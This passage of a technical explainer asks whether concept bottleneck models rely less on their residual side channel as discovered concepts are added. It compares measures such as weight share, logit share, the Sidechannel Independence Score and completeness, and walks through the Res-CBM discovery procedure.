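# Does reliance on the residual shrink as discovered concepts are added to a concept bottleneck model?

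## What does it mean for a model to rely less on its residual?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have names for, then computes its answer from those scores alone. The model is designed this way so that a person can check its answer. For example, a radiologist who wonders why the model graded a knee x-ray as severe arthritis can look up its scores for "bone spur" and "narrow joint space" and change a score that looks wrong.

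Lists of named concepts tend to be incomplete, which lowers accuracy. Many concept bottleneck models therefore add a residual (or side channel), a second route from input to answer that carries unnamed information. Discovery methods then try to turn the contents of the residual into further named concepts. If they succeed, one would expect the model to depend less on the residual. No published study appears to track this dependence as each concept is added, so the evidence has to come from accuracy before and after discovery, tests with concepts removed, measures of how much a trained model uses its side channel, and one large language model. "Less" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence is hard to interpret without specifying which.

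### From pixels to concepts to a class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named the design and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. A survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), *What's in the Bottle?*, gives a simpler example, in which a model classifies a photograph of a living room. A neural network turns the pixels into features, a long list of numbers that a person can't interpret individually. A second step turns the features into concept scores, such as 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "brightness" and 0.8 for "bed". The last step is usually a linear layer. For each type of room, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the type with the highest total.

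There is no bed in this photograph, so the "bed" score is wrong and pushes the answer towards "bedroom". A user who notices can set the score to 0, which changes the answer to "living room" without retraining. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It works because the design assumes that the concept scores contain all the image's information about the class.

The list of concepts is the concept bank. Early models needed people to label the training images for every concept in the bank, which is slow and expensive. CLIP offered a way to avoid this labelling. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that matching images and texts are close together in one shared space and mismatched ones are far apart. The word "stripes"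 and a photograph of a zebra both have positions in that space. In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the resulting concept scores as c = W·f, where f is the image's feature vector and each row of W is the vector of one word, so a concept bank can be little more than a list of words.

A score obtained this way may not track what the word means. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a given concept. On a dataset of monuments and another of birds, the two groups had almost identical average CLIP scores. CLIP seems to respond largely to what usually goes with the class.

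To measure how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts, researchers usually compare it with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the features f. If the concept scores are W·f and the final layer multiplies them by a matrix A, the class scores are A·(W·f) = (A·W)·f, so the concept model is also a linear classifier on the features. The probe's matrix can be any matrix, including A·W, so the concept model cannot fit the training data better than the probe.

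The probe's accuracy is only an approximate ceiling for a concept model. A concept model sometimes does better on new images because its restrictions can guard against overfitting, and the argument for the ceiling doesn't cover models that compute their concept scores nonlinearly. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports a concept model that averaged 86.97% over 11 image datasets, against 87.38% for the probe, and slightly beat the probe on two of them. Two older concept models in the same comparison fell about 1.7 and 4 points short of the probe on average. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a model that beats the probe on all three datasets in its main comparison.

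### What concept banks leave out

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept set as incomplete when the concepts cannot fully explain the task, and treats incompleteness as the realistic case. One reason to agree is that nobody usually knows all the relevant concepts in advance, as Knab and colleagues point out. Another, from Shang and colleagues, is that words can describe only part of what an image shows. A vocabulary that was not written for the task may also miss the details that matter for it. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a concept model with a fixed general vocabulary roughly matched CLIP across seven datasets. But when naming bird species without training on the bird data, it scored 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. The paper tentatively attributes this gap to the vocabulary having too few of the attributes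 that tell birds apart.

The cleanest measurement of the downside comes from deliberately removing concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a residual on both the full concept bank and a reduced one. They used two datasets, one of 50 animal classes (AwA2) and one of 200 bird species (CUB).

| Task | Concepts in the bank | Accuracy, concepts only | Accuracy, with residual | Gap in points |
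|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85 | 91.9% | 92.8% | 0.9 |
| Animals | 9 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.3 |
| Birds | 112 | 71.3% | 71.8% | 0.5 |
| Birds | 22 | 49.0% | 68.2% | 19.2 |

The loss on the animals came from information missing from the nine remaining concepts, not from poor concept detection. A linear classifier given the true values of those concepts reached only 76.2%, compared with 91.8% for the model with a residual.

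Whether the 112 concepts in the bird rows are complete depends on which labels one uses. The standard version of the dataset gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, and a linear classifier can identify the species from those labels every time. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the original labels, which record what an annotator saw in each photograph. Its best classifier reached 37.5% species accuracy from these labels, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. The original labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the difference suggests that the concept scores in those models carry considerable information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. A small gap between "concepts only" and "with residual" can therefore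 come from either a good concept bank or leakage.

### Adding a residual

The simplest residual to understand is the one in Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. "Post-hoc" means that they start from a network that somebody has already trained. For each concept they obtain a vector in the network's feature space, either from CLIP's text encoder or from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. They project an image's features onto these vectors to get its concept scores, and fit a sparse linear classifier from the scores to the classes. Then they freeze all of it. Only after that do they fit a second linear classifier, this time on the raw features, and add its output to that of the first:

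*prediction = concept classifier(concept scores) + residual classifier(features)*

They call the result a hybrid model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a bank of 170 labelled concepts gave 52.0% accuracy. Adding the residual raised this to 68.0%, close to the 70.1% that a linear probe reached on the same features.

The concept classifier was fitted before the residual, so deleting the residual restores the original concept model exactly. This makes the residual's effect easy to isolate. Adding the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so it must have changed the answer on at least 16% of the test images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that these changes were mostly on images where the concept model had low confidence and was probably wrong.

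Even in this arrangement, the concepts explain only the part of the prediction that passes through them. The concept weights in the hybrid are the same as before, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a concept's net effect may differ, since the residual has access to every feature, including those that signal the concept. They tested models in ten scenarios where a concept was misleading. In one, the training photographs of tables all contained a dog and the test photographs did not, so the model had learned to treat dogs as evidence of tables. Deleting the misleading weight, such as the one from "dog" to "table", and rescaling the others raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points in the models without a residual and 5.8 points in the hybrids. The researchers suspect that some information about the deleted concept remained in the residual. The difference was much smaller in a later study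 in which 30 volunteers chose what to delete (9.9 points against 9.4).

Other models train both parts together. In the common design that *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage* uses, a single encoder outputs concept scores and a set of free, unlabelled numbers, and one predictor takes them all as input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such a predictor to work from the concepts alone can cut accuracy substantially. Part of that drop may occur because the predictor was never trained to work without the free numbers, rather than because concepts are missing. Where the concepts and the free numbers carry the same information, the predictor may learn to use either. Deleting the residual from a jointly trained model therefore leaves a predictor that was not fitted to work from concepts alone, whereas deleting it from the post-hoc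 hybrid restores one that was.

### Capacity, need and reliance

"The residual shrinks" can refer to a drop in capacity, need or reliance. *Capacity* is how much the residual could carry, for example how many numbers it consists of, and can be read from the model's design. *Need* is how much worse the best predictor restricted to the concepts does than the best predictor that also has the residual. It depends on the task, the concept scores and the kind of predictor allowed. *Reliance* is how much a particular trained model's outputs depend on its residual, whether or not the residual is needed. The usual way to measure reliance is to replace the residual with a value that does not depend on the input and see what changes.

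Two toy models show how far these can come apart. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a residual made of a single neuron that encodes the class outright. Suppose that in some dataset the cats are exactly the animals with whiskers and a tail, that each concept scores 1 or 0, and that the neuron z is positive for cats and negative for everything else:

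*Model A: answer "cat" if z > 0*

*Model B: answer "cat" if whiskers + tail + 0·z₁ + … + 0·z₅₀₀ > 1.5*

Both models always predict correctly. Model A relies completely on a residual of one number, while Model B has a residual of 500 numbers and uses none of them. The need for the residual is zero in both cases, since whiskers and tail are enough to determine the label. Ranking the models by residual size would wrongly make Model A the more interpretable one.

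Need also depends on the predictor, as Debot and Marra illustrate with another small example. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but no linear layer can compute it from the two scores. If the four combinations are equally common, the best accuracy a linear layer can reach is 75%. If a residual supplies one neuron for "first but not second" and another for "second but not first", the layer only has to add them. The same concept bank can therefore leave a large need under a linear predictor and none under a neural network. With the linear predictor, adding more concepts that name things in the image would be an odd remedy, because the predictor lacks a way to combine the concepts it already has.

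Trained models show the same separations. Marcou and colleagues varied the residual in their bird model with 22 concepts between 20 and 500 numbers. Under ordinary training, the larger residual left the model almost deaf to correction: its accuracy barely moved as they replaced more and more of its concept scores with the true values. They then added a penalty for wrong answers given after such corrections, and the model with 500 numbers responded about as strongly as the one with 20. The capacity was the same with and without the penalty, and the behaviour was very different. (Response to correction is only an indirect sign of reliance, and more so here, since in this design a correction to a concept also updates the residual.)

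The residual's capacity can also fall while the model's need for it stays the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the residual from a language model built on concepts. The share of the computation that passed through concepts necessarily rose to 100%, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

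The need for a residual can also fall while its capacity stays the same. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment with 527 concepts taken from CLIP's text encoder in place of the 170 labelled ones. The residual classifier still had full access to the features, but the accuracy it added fell from 16 points to about 9. The two banks differ in kind as well as in length, so this comparison doesn't show that the number of concepts alone caused the drop. The result does fit the table above, where need was large with few concepts and nearly vanished with many.

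In the procedure of Shang and colleagues, each discovery round removes one unnamed direction from the residual and adds a named concept in its place, so capacity falls by one each round, however informative the concept is. Need should also fall if the concept is informative. But reliance might not fall, since Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy made significant use of their side channels even on a task where the concepts were sufficient.

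## How can reliance on the residual be measured?

Testing whether a discovery round makes a model rely less on its residual requires a measure of that reliance. One method adds up the residual's weights or its contributions to the model's scores. Another switches the residual off and measures how much accuracy drops or how many answers change. A third estimates how much of the relevant information the concepts contain. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

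### Adding up weights and contributions

If the last step of a model is a linear layer, it has one weight for each concept score and one for each number in the residual. The simplest measure adds up the sizes of these weights, ignoring their signs, and takes the fraction that belongs to the residual:

*weight share = Σ|residual weights| ÷ (Σ|concept weights| + Σ|residual weights|)*

Debot and Marra compared the two totals in a model that predicts from photographs whether a celebrity is young. They trained it once for accuracy alone and once with a penalty for using the residual. The two versions were about equally accurate (84.94% and 84.75%), but the penalty shifted the weight substantially from unnamed residual neurons to concepts such as "gray hair".

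This measure is flawed because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input. Suppose a model has one concept and one residual number, each with a weight of 1, so the weight share is 50%. Multiplying the residual number by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the weight share drops to about 1%. Two ways to avoid this are to put all the inputs on the same scale first, or to use contributions (each weight times its input) instead of weights.

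The contributions to a class add up to its logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. In a linear layer the logit splits exactly into a part from the concepts and a part from the residual. This gives a second measure, which one calculates for each prediction and then averages:

*logit share = |residual part| ÷ (|concept part| + |residual part|)*

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the complement of this measure, the concepts' share of the logit. That share includes both the language model's "known" concepts, which have human labels, and its "unknown" concepts, which it learned without labels. Measuring only the known concepts' share would require counting the unknown ones with the residual.

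To see how the logit share relates to the answer, suppose a two-class model adds a concept part and a residual part to get a single score, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In the first two rows below, the residual varies from image to image and averages zero. The third row describes a different model, whose residual is +5.0 for every image.

| Concept part | Residual part | Score and answer | Residual's share | With residual at zero | With residual at its mean |
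|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0, cat | 33% | +2.0, cat | +2.0, cat |
| +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2, dog | 60% | +0.4, cat | +0.4, cat |
| −3.0 | +5.0 | +2.0, cat | 62.5% | −3.0, dog | +2.0, cat |

In the first row, the residual supplies a third of the score. Dropping it doesn't change the answer, but it lowers the model's confidence in "cat" from 95% to 88%, using the usual conversion to probabilities. In the second row, the residual has 60% of the score, and dropping it flips the answer. With a single score like this one, setting the residual to zero can flip the answer only if the residual is larger than the rest of the score and has the opposite sign.

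The residual in the third row has the largest share, but it carries no information about the image. It is a fixed bias toward "cat", which the model could have stored as a constant in its last layer. Replacing the residual with its mean changes nothing on any image, while setting it to zero changes the model's answer on this one.

### Why a share can mislead

Most concept models have one logit per class instead of a single score. The probabilities then depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged, but it can change the logit share. Suppose the "cat" logit consists of 2.0 from the concepts and 1.0 from the residual, and both parts of the "dog" logit are zero. The model gives "cat" a probability of 95%, and the residual's share of that logit is 33%. Adding 7.0 to the residual part of both logits keeps the probability at 95% but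 raises the residual's share to 80%. Adding the 7.0 to the concept parts instead lowers the share to 10%.

The same thing can happen in a language model, where each next token has its own logit. Adding one fixed vector to every token's row in the output matrix doesn't change the probabilities but can change the shares. A partial remedy is to subtract from each part its average over the classes, and then its average over the inputs. The first step removes shifts like the 7.0, and the second removes constant residuals like the one in the table.

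A residual with a small share can also change the prediction. Suppose "cat" gets 10.0 from the concepts and nothing from the residual, while "dog" gets 9.5 from the concepts and 1.0 from the residual. The model predicts "dog", by 10.5 to 10.0. The residual makes up less than 10% of the winning logit, but without it the prediction would be "cat". Most of the concepts' contribution is common to both classes, so it doesn't separate them. In the difference between the two logits, the concepts contribute −0.5 and the residual +1.0, so the residual's share of the difference is 67%.

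Contributions can also cancel. Suppose the residual has two neurons that contribute +3.0 and −3.0, and the concept part contributes +2.0. Summing the neurons before taking the absolute value gives the residual a share of zero, while taking the absolute values first gives it 75%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sums first, within each group. This is reasonable for describing the net effect on one output, but it hides large contributions that offset each other.

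Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid some of these problems by dividing up the reduction in the model's prediction error instead of the logit. Their Concept Channel Importance is the concepts' share of that reduction:

*concept channel importance = φ(concepts) ÷ (φ(concepts) + φ(residual))*

Here φ is a Shapley value, a way of splitting a joint gain between contributors. To compute it, one adds the concepts and the residual in both orders and averages what each contributes. If the two channels duplicate each other completely, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each averages half. The measure doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit, and it also works when the final step is a neural network. But it requires deciding what it means for a channel to be absent.

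### Switching the residual off

A more direct test is to run the trained model in concept-only mode, with the residual replaced by something that does not depend on the input. The simplest thing to record is how much accuracy the model loses:

*accuracy loss = accuracy in normal mode − accuracy in concept-only mode*

Debot and Marra propose counting unchanged answers instead. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the fraction of inputs on which the two modes agree:

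*SIS = (number of inputs with the same answer in both modes) ÷ (number of inputs)*

A score of 100% means that removing the residual never changes an answer on the inputs tested. In the table above, the first row would count as agreement and the second as disagreement.

Accuracy can change only on inputs where the answer changes, so the accuracy loss cannot exceed 1 − SIS, though it can be much smaller. Suppose removing the residual changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, making 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers correct. The accuracy loss is zero, but the SIS is 80%. The residual decided a fifth of the answers, which someone trying to understand the model would want to know. The SIS does not measure whether answers are correct, since two modes that make the same mistake agree. It also misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer.

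The SIS can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the others. If a model calls 95% of patients healthy, and in concept-only mode calls all of them healthy, its SIS is 95% even though its concepts have no influence on the answer in that mode. It would help to report the SIS alongside the share of the model's normal answers that match the most common one. Debot and Marra faced a related imbalance in a task that involves adding two handwritten digits, where each possible sum is a separate yes-or-no output and nearly all of them are "no". They therefore used a stricter version of the score, which requires all the outputs for an input to match.

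### What to put in the residual's place

As the third row of the table showed, the result can depend on what replaces the residual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, examine this problem for neural networks in general. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component can hurt a model. *Deletion*, the effect we want to measure, is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may resemble the value for some other input or be a value that never occurred in training. For example, replacing a sparrow's residual with a gull's may make a bird model answer "gull", which is worse than having no residual information.

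Four replacements are common or have been proposed: zero, the mean, the value from a randomly chosen other input, and the constant that changes the model's outputs least. Li and Janson recommend this best constant:

*a\* = the value a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)*

where L is a measure of the difference between two outputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from the individual constants it might produce, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from another replacement must therefore be spoofing.

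Li and Janson also measured the differences in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which it has to work out who received an object. For the median component, replacement with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 18% as much as with a random draw, and 33% as much as with the mean. The percentages may be quite different for the residuals of concept models, but they suggest that a careless replacement can account for most of the measured effect.

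Training can make some replacements fairer than others. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch off the whole side channel during training, so the final classifier is trained on some zeros and zero is a natural replacement at test time. A model trained without this step may never have received a zero residual. Debot and Marra define their replacement as a distribution over the residuals in the training set. They simplify this to the mean when residuals are long lists of numbers, and they use a replacement learned during training for models trained with their penalty.

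A study of successive discovery rounds should use the same rule for choosing the residual's replacement in every round. Switching from zero to the mean halfway through could make reliance appear to fall even if the model had not changed.

### How many test inputs are enough

Like any measurement on a sample, the SIS has a margin of error. Debot and Marra calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the score on n test inputs is off by ε or more:

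*P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)*

Their example gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. With their margin of 2 points, the right-hand side is about 0.90, which guarantees only 10% confidence. A 2-point margin at 95% confidence would take around 4,600 inputs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the true score is, but the usual normal approximation also gives a wider interval than theirs, from 57% to 63%.

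The error matters for discovery rounds because one new concept among a hundred might move the score by only a point or so. With a fresh sample of 1,000 inputs in each round, the difference between two scores near 60% would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points under the normal approximation. Using the same inputs in every round reduces the margin, since only inputs that switch between agreement and disagreement add noise. For example, if 30 of 1,000 inputs switch to agreement and 20 switch away, the score rises by 1 point with a margin of about 1.4, which is still too large to show that the rise is real. Measuring the effect of a single concept may require many thousands of test inputs, or a comparison across several rounds at once.

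### Separating reliance from need

Concept-only mode leaves the rest of the trained model frozen, so it measures reliance. To measure need, one has to refit the classifier on the concept scores alone, giving it a chance to make the best of them, and compare it with a classifier fitted on the concepts and the residual together:

*need = accuracy fitted with concepts and residual − accuracy fitted with concepts alone*

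Marcou and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training separate models with and without a residual. The 0.5-point gap they found on birds with 112 concepts therefore estimates how much the residual is needed, but does not by itself show how heavily the model with the residual uses it.

A model can rely on the residual much more than it needs it. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the same bird dataset, using majority-vote concept labels that suffice to identify every species. A model with concepts alone was 75% accurate and one with an ordinary residual was 79% accurate, so the need for the residual was about 4 points. Replacing the residual with random values reduced the second model's accuracy to 4%.

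Some of this collapse is probably due to spoofing, since a random residual can point to the wrong species. But the researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping the residual and giving each image the concept scores of another randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%. The model evidently relied mostly on the residual, although the concepts could have served nearly as well.

Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a good response to interventions is not enough to rule out heavy use of the residual. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, as you might expect from a model that works mainly from its concepts. A study that only tested interventions might therefore have missed how heavily the model used the residual.

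The last measure comes from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their completeness score is the fraction of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain:

*C = I(y; c) ÷ I(y; c, x)*

where y is the answer, c the concepts and x the input. The mutual information I(y; c) is the amount by which knowing c reduces uncertainty about y. Suppose there are four equally common classes, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. If the concepts narrow the choice to two classes, they supply 1 bit. If the image settles the matter completely, it supplies both, and C is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing once the concepts are known.

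These quantities are hard to compute directly for images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a side-channel model. They train a small extra network to guess the residual from the concepts, and compare predictions that use this guess with predictions that use the real residual:

*C ≈ (H(y) + average log-probability of the right answer with the guessed residual) ÷ (H(y) + average log-probability of the right answer with the real residual)*

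H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything. On both bird photographs and hospital records, the score rose towards 1 as models were trained with more groups of concepts, and reached 1 once the concepts contained all the relevant information in the input. The concepts came from existing lists and were not discovered in a residual, but the experiment is a useful template for tracking completeness as a concept bank grows.

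Havasi and colleagues also present the completeness score as a measure of how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra convincingly dispute this. The earlier toy model outputs "cat" whenever a single residual neuron is positive. In a dataset where whiskers and a tail identify every cat, the extra network can predict the neuron perfectly from those two concepts, so completeness is 1 even though the model doesn't use its concepts at all. In true concept-only mode, the neuron would be constant and the model would always give the same answer, so the SIS would be 50% if half the animals were cats.

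*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) found significant amounts of this kind of duplication, which it calls concept-residual overlap, in standard models on five datasets.

Completeness is closer to measuring how much the model needs the residual, but it assumes a flexible predictor. In the earlier example where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, completeness is also 1, because the extra network can compute combinations that a linear layer cannot.

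### What a round-by-round study should report

After each discovery round, a study should report at least the SIS, the accuracy in both modes and the accuracy of a classifier refitted on the concepts alone, all on the same test inputs. The refitted classifier shows whether the new concept reduced the need for the residual, and the SIS shows whether the model's answers depend less on it. If the final layer is linear, the logit share is also useful once constant shifts are removed, because it can show a gradual change before any answers flip. The weight share is easy to compute but adds little unless the inputs are on a common scale, and completeness is mainly an alternative to refitting.

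Any one of these numbers could be misleading on its own. If the need for the residual falls from 5 points to 1 while the SIS stays at 60%, the new concepts are informative, but the model still takes the same information from the residual. If the SIS rises while need stays the same, a training penalty on the residual may be the cause, rather than the new concepts. The model may then lose accuracy, and the concept bank is no better than before. If the logit share falls while the SIS stays steady, the residual may contribute less overall but still decide the close cases.

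Leakage can distort all of these measures, because they treat whatever passes through a concept score as belonging to that concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained an ordinary concept model, with no residual, on photographs of clothing. It reached 91% accuracy, while a linear classifier given the true values of the same eight concepts reached only 60%. The concept model's SIS is 100% by definition because it has no residual to remove, but much of its accuracy depends on information that the concept names don't account for. Two models in the same comparison that pass on only yes-or-no concepts scored 52% and 58%. A round-by-round study would therefore benefit from converting its concept scores to yes or no, as Debot and Marra did. Otherwise the residual might appear to shrink only because its contents had moved into the concept scores.

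## What happens to the residual in one round of concept discovery?

Shang and colleagues designed their Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-CBM) to replace one residual direction with a named concept in each round. The rounds continue until no residual is left.

### The starting model

The procedure uses two lists of words. The *candidate bank* holds every word that discovery may use to name a concept. Shang and colleagues fill it with nouns and adjectives from scene graphs, which describe photographs as objects with attributes and relationships. They want simple words such as "black" and "leg" rather than long descriptions of a whole insect, because several classes can share a simple word.

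The *base bank* holds the concepts the model starts with. It combines a general-purpose list from earlier research with words that ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, links to the class names, for example as parts or properties. It keeps only words that also appear in the candidate bank. Shang and colleagues started with 237 words for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and 372 for CIFAR-100.

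An image with features f gets its concept scores W·f in the usual way. The residual consists of D more vectors of the same length, which have random starting values and no names. Stacked into a matrix U, they give the image D residual scores, U·f. Each set of scores has its own linear classifier, and the model adds the two outputs:

*prediction = concept classifier(W·f) + residual classifier(U·f)*

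The starting residual had D = 10 vectors for CIFAR-10, 15 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for the bird dataset. Although these residuals are much smaller than the base banks, 10 vectors are enough to build any linear classifier on the features for 10 classes, since each vector can hold the weights for one class, if we ignore the model's rescaling of its scores. The starting residual on CIFAR-10 is therefore about as powerful as the one in the post-hoc hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which uses every feature. On CIFAR-100, 15 vectors cannot express every linear classifier.

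### Two passes per batch

During training, each batch of images goes through the model twice. The first pass ignores the residual and adjusts only the concept classifier:

*first pass: minimise L(concept classifier(W·f), y) + λ·Ω(concept classifier)*

L is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right answer y a high probability. Ω is a penalty on complicated classifiers, and λ sets its strength. The second pass freezes the concept classifier and adjusts the residual classifier together with the vectors in U:

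*second pass: minimise L(concept classifier(W·f) + residual classifier(U·f), y) + λ·Ω(residual classifier)*

Suppose that, using only the base words, the model gives a photograph of a honeybee a 30% chance of being a honeybee and a 60% chance of being a dragonfly. The first pass changes the concept weights to raise the 30% as far as possible with those words. The second pass holds the resulting scores fixed and looks for directions in the features that move more of the probability to "honeybee".

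Res-CBM trains its concept classifier without the residual, as the post-hoc hybrid does. The accuracy it loses when it predicts from concepts alone should therefore be a fair estimate of how much the residual is needed, at least for a linear predictor.

### Exchanging a residual vector for a word

A discovery round begins by deleting one of the D residual vectors and creating a new vector, v, on the concept side. v starts at the average of the base bank's word vectors, plus random noise. This puts it in a plausible region for a word but not next to any particular candidate, where it might get stuck. Its weight for each class starts at the cosine similarity between v and the class name.

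Training then continues with two passes per batch. The first now adjusts v and its weights along with the existing concept classifier, and adds a term that pulls v towards real words:

*first pass: minimise L(concept classifier(W·f) + new classifier(v·f), y) + α·S(v) + λ·Ω(both classifiers)*

*S(v) = 1 − average cosine similarity between v and its M nearest candidate words*

Shang and colleagues set M to 5 and α to 0.1. If the five nearest words have similarities to v of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the average is 0.70, so S(v) is 0.30 and the term adds 0.03 to the loss. The second pass freezes everything on the concept side and retrains the remaining D − 1 residual vectors.

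With a small M, v tends to settle on one word early and stay near it, while with a large M it oscillates between words. If α is too low, v ends up far from every word and the choice of name is almost random, while too high an α pulls v toward words at the expense of classification. The cross-entropy determines which of the five words v approaches. One concept discovered this way, "nectar", helped the model tell honeybees from dragonflies.

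The first pass trains v on the concept classifier's errors, which the residual as a whole had been correcting. No step copies the deleted residual vector into v, although Shang and colleagues describe the round as converting a residual vector into a concept. The new concept may therefore recover what the deleted vector carried, something another residual vector carried, or very little. In the second pass, the remaining vectors can also take over part of the deleted vector's role.

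### Why an empty residual proves little

After D rounds, the residual's capacity is zero even if every word the procedure found is useless. The meaningful result is therefore how much accuracy remains, not that the residual disappeared.

Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy with concepts alone and 70% with its residual. If it finishes at 69%, the discovered concepts have recovered nine of the ten points that the residual supplied. If it finishes at 61%, the procedure has done little more than delete the residual. The Sidechannel Independence Score is 100% in both cases. (On CIFAR-10, the finished Res-CBM came within a point of the linear probe.)

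A similar problem affects the rounds in between. If all the parts are refitted together perfectly, adding v cannot raise the training loss in concept-only mode, because the classifier could give v a weight of zero. Replacing a residual vector with v also cannot lower the loss with the residual, because D free vectors can do anything that D − 1 free vectors and v can do. The gap between the two modes therefore cannot widen, and some of any narrowing may come from a weaker residual rather than better concepts. Freezing the concept classifier in the second pass loosens this guarantee, but the tendency remains. A useful control would delete one residual vector per round without adding a concept, and compare the accuracy with and without discovery at each step.

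### Procedures that measure the remainder

Some methods don't empty the residual on a schedule, so its size after each round can tell us something. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, first train an image classifier in a feature space aligned with CLIP's, so that words have positions in it. They then approximate each class's weights by a weighted sum of word vectors:

*remainder = class weights − Σ (coefficient × word vector)*

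Each round finds the word whose vector is most nearly parallel to the remainder, in either direction, and subtracts the multiple of that vector that leaves the shortest remainder. The process stops when the remainder's squared length falls below a threshold or no words are left. If the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the remainder is s, the subtraction multiplies the squared length by 1 − s². A word with a similarity of 0.3 removes only 9% of the squared length, and it would take 25 such rounds to bring it below a tenth of its starting value.

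If the words run out while the remainder is still large, the vocabulary can't reproduce the classifier. But the remainder's length is only loosely related to accuracy, because its effect also depends on how much the images differ along its direction. A short remainder can therefore change more answers than a long one.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead measure the remainder in a model's outputs. They train a black-box "teacher" on the image features and try to reproduce its outputs with as few concepts as possible. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They name the patterns only after selecting them.

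In each round, they fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares and call the unexplained part R. From a shortlist of candidates, they add the one that best matches R, then refit and compute:

*explained variance = 1 − variance of R ÷ variance of the teacher's outputs*

Selection can stop, for example, when the concept model's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, or when neither accuracy nor explained variance has improved for a set number of rounds. The finished model has no residual channel, so R only tracks progress. A plateau well below 100% would show that the candidates cannot explain the rest of the teacher's behaviour. However, the target is the teacher's behaviour rather than the truth. Stammer and colleagues point out that the concept model will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on.

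### Why need cannot rise in principle

Under ideal conditions, adding a concept cannot increase the need for a residual, whichever procedure supplies the concept. The proof is short if we measure need by cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

Let C be the concept scores, X the input and Y the right answer. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) splits the cross-entropy of any predictor into two parts:

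*cross-entropy = H(Y|C) + mismatch*

The mismatch, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect predictor, so the lowest possible cross-entropy from the concepts is H(Y|C). From the whole input it is H(Y|X). The model computes the concepts from the input, so knowing them as well as the input adds nothing. The excess that a concept-only predictor must pay is therefore:

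*need = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|C)*

This is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), the amount of information the input X adds about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines a concept set as complete when this quantity is close to zero.

Now add a concept c'. The uncertainty given the whole input stays the same, so the change in need is:

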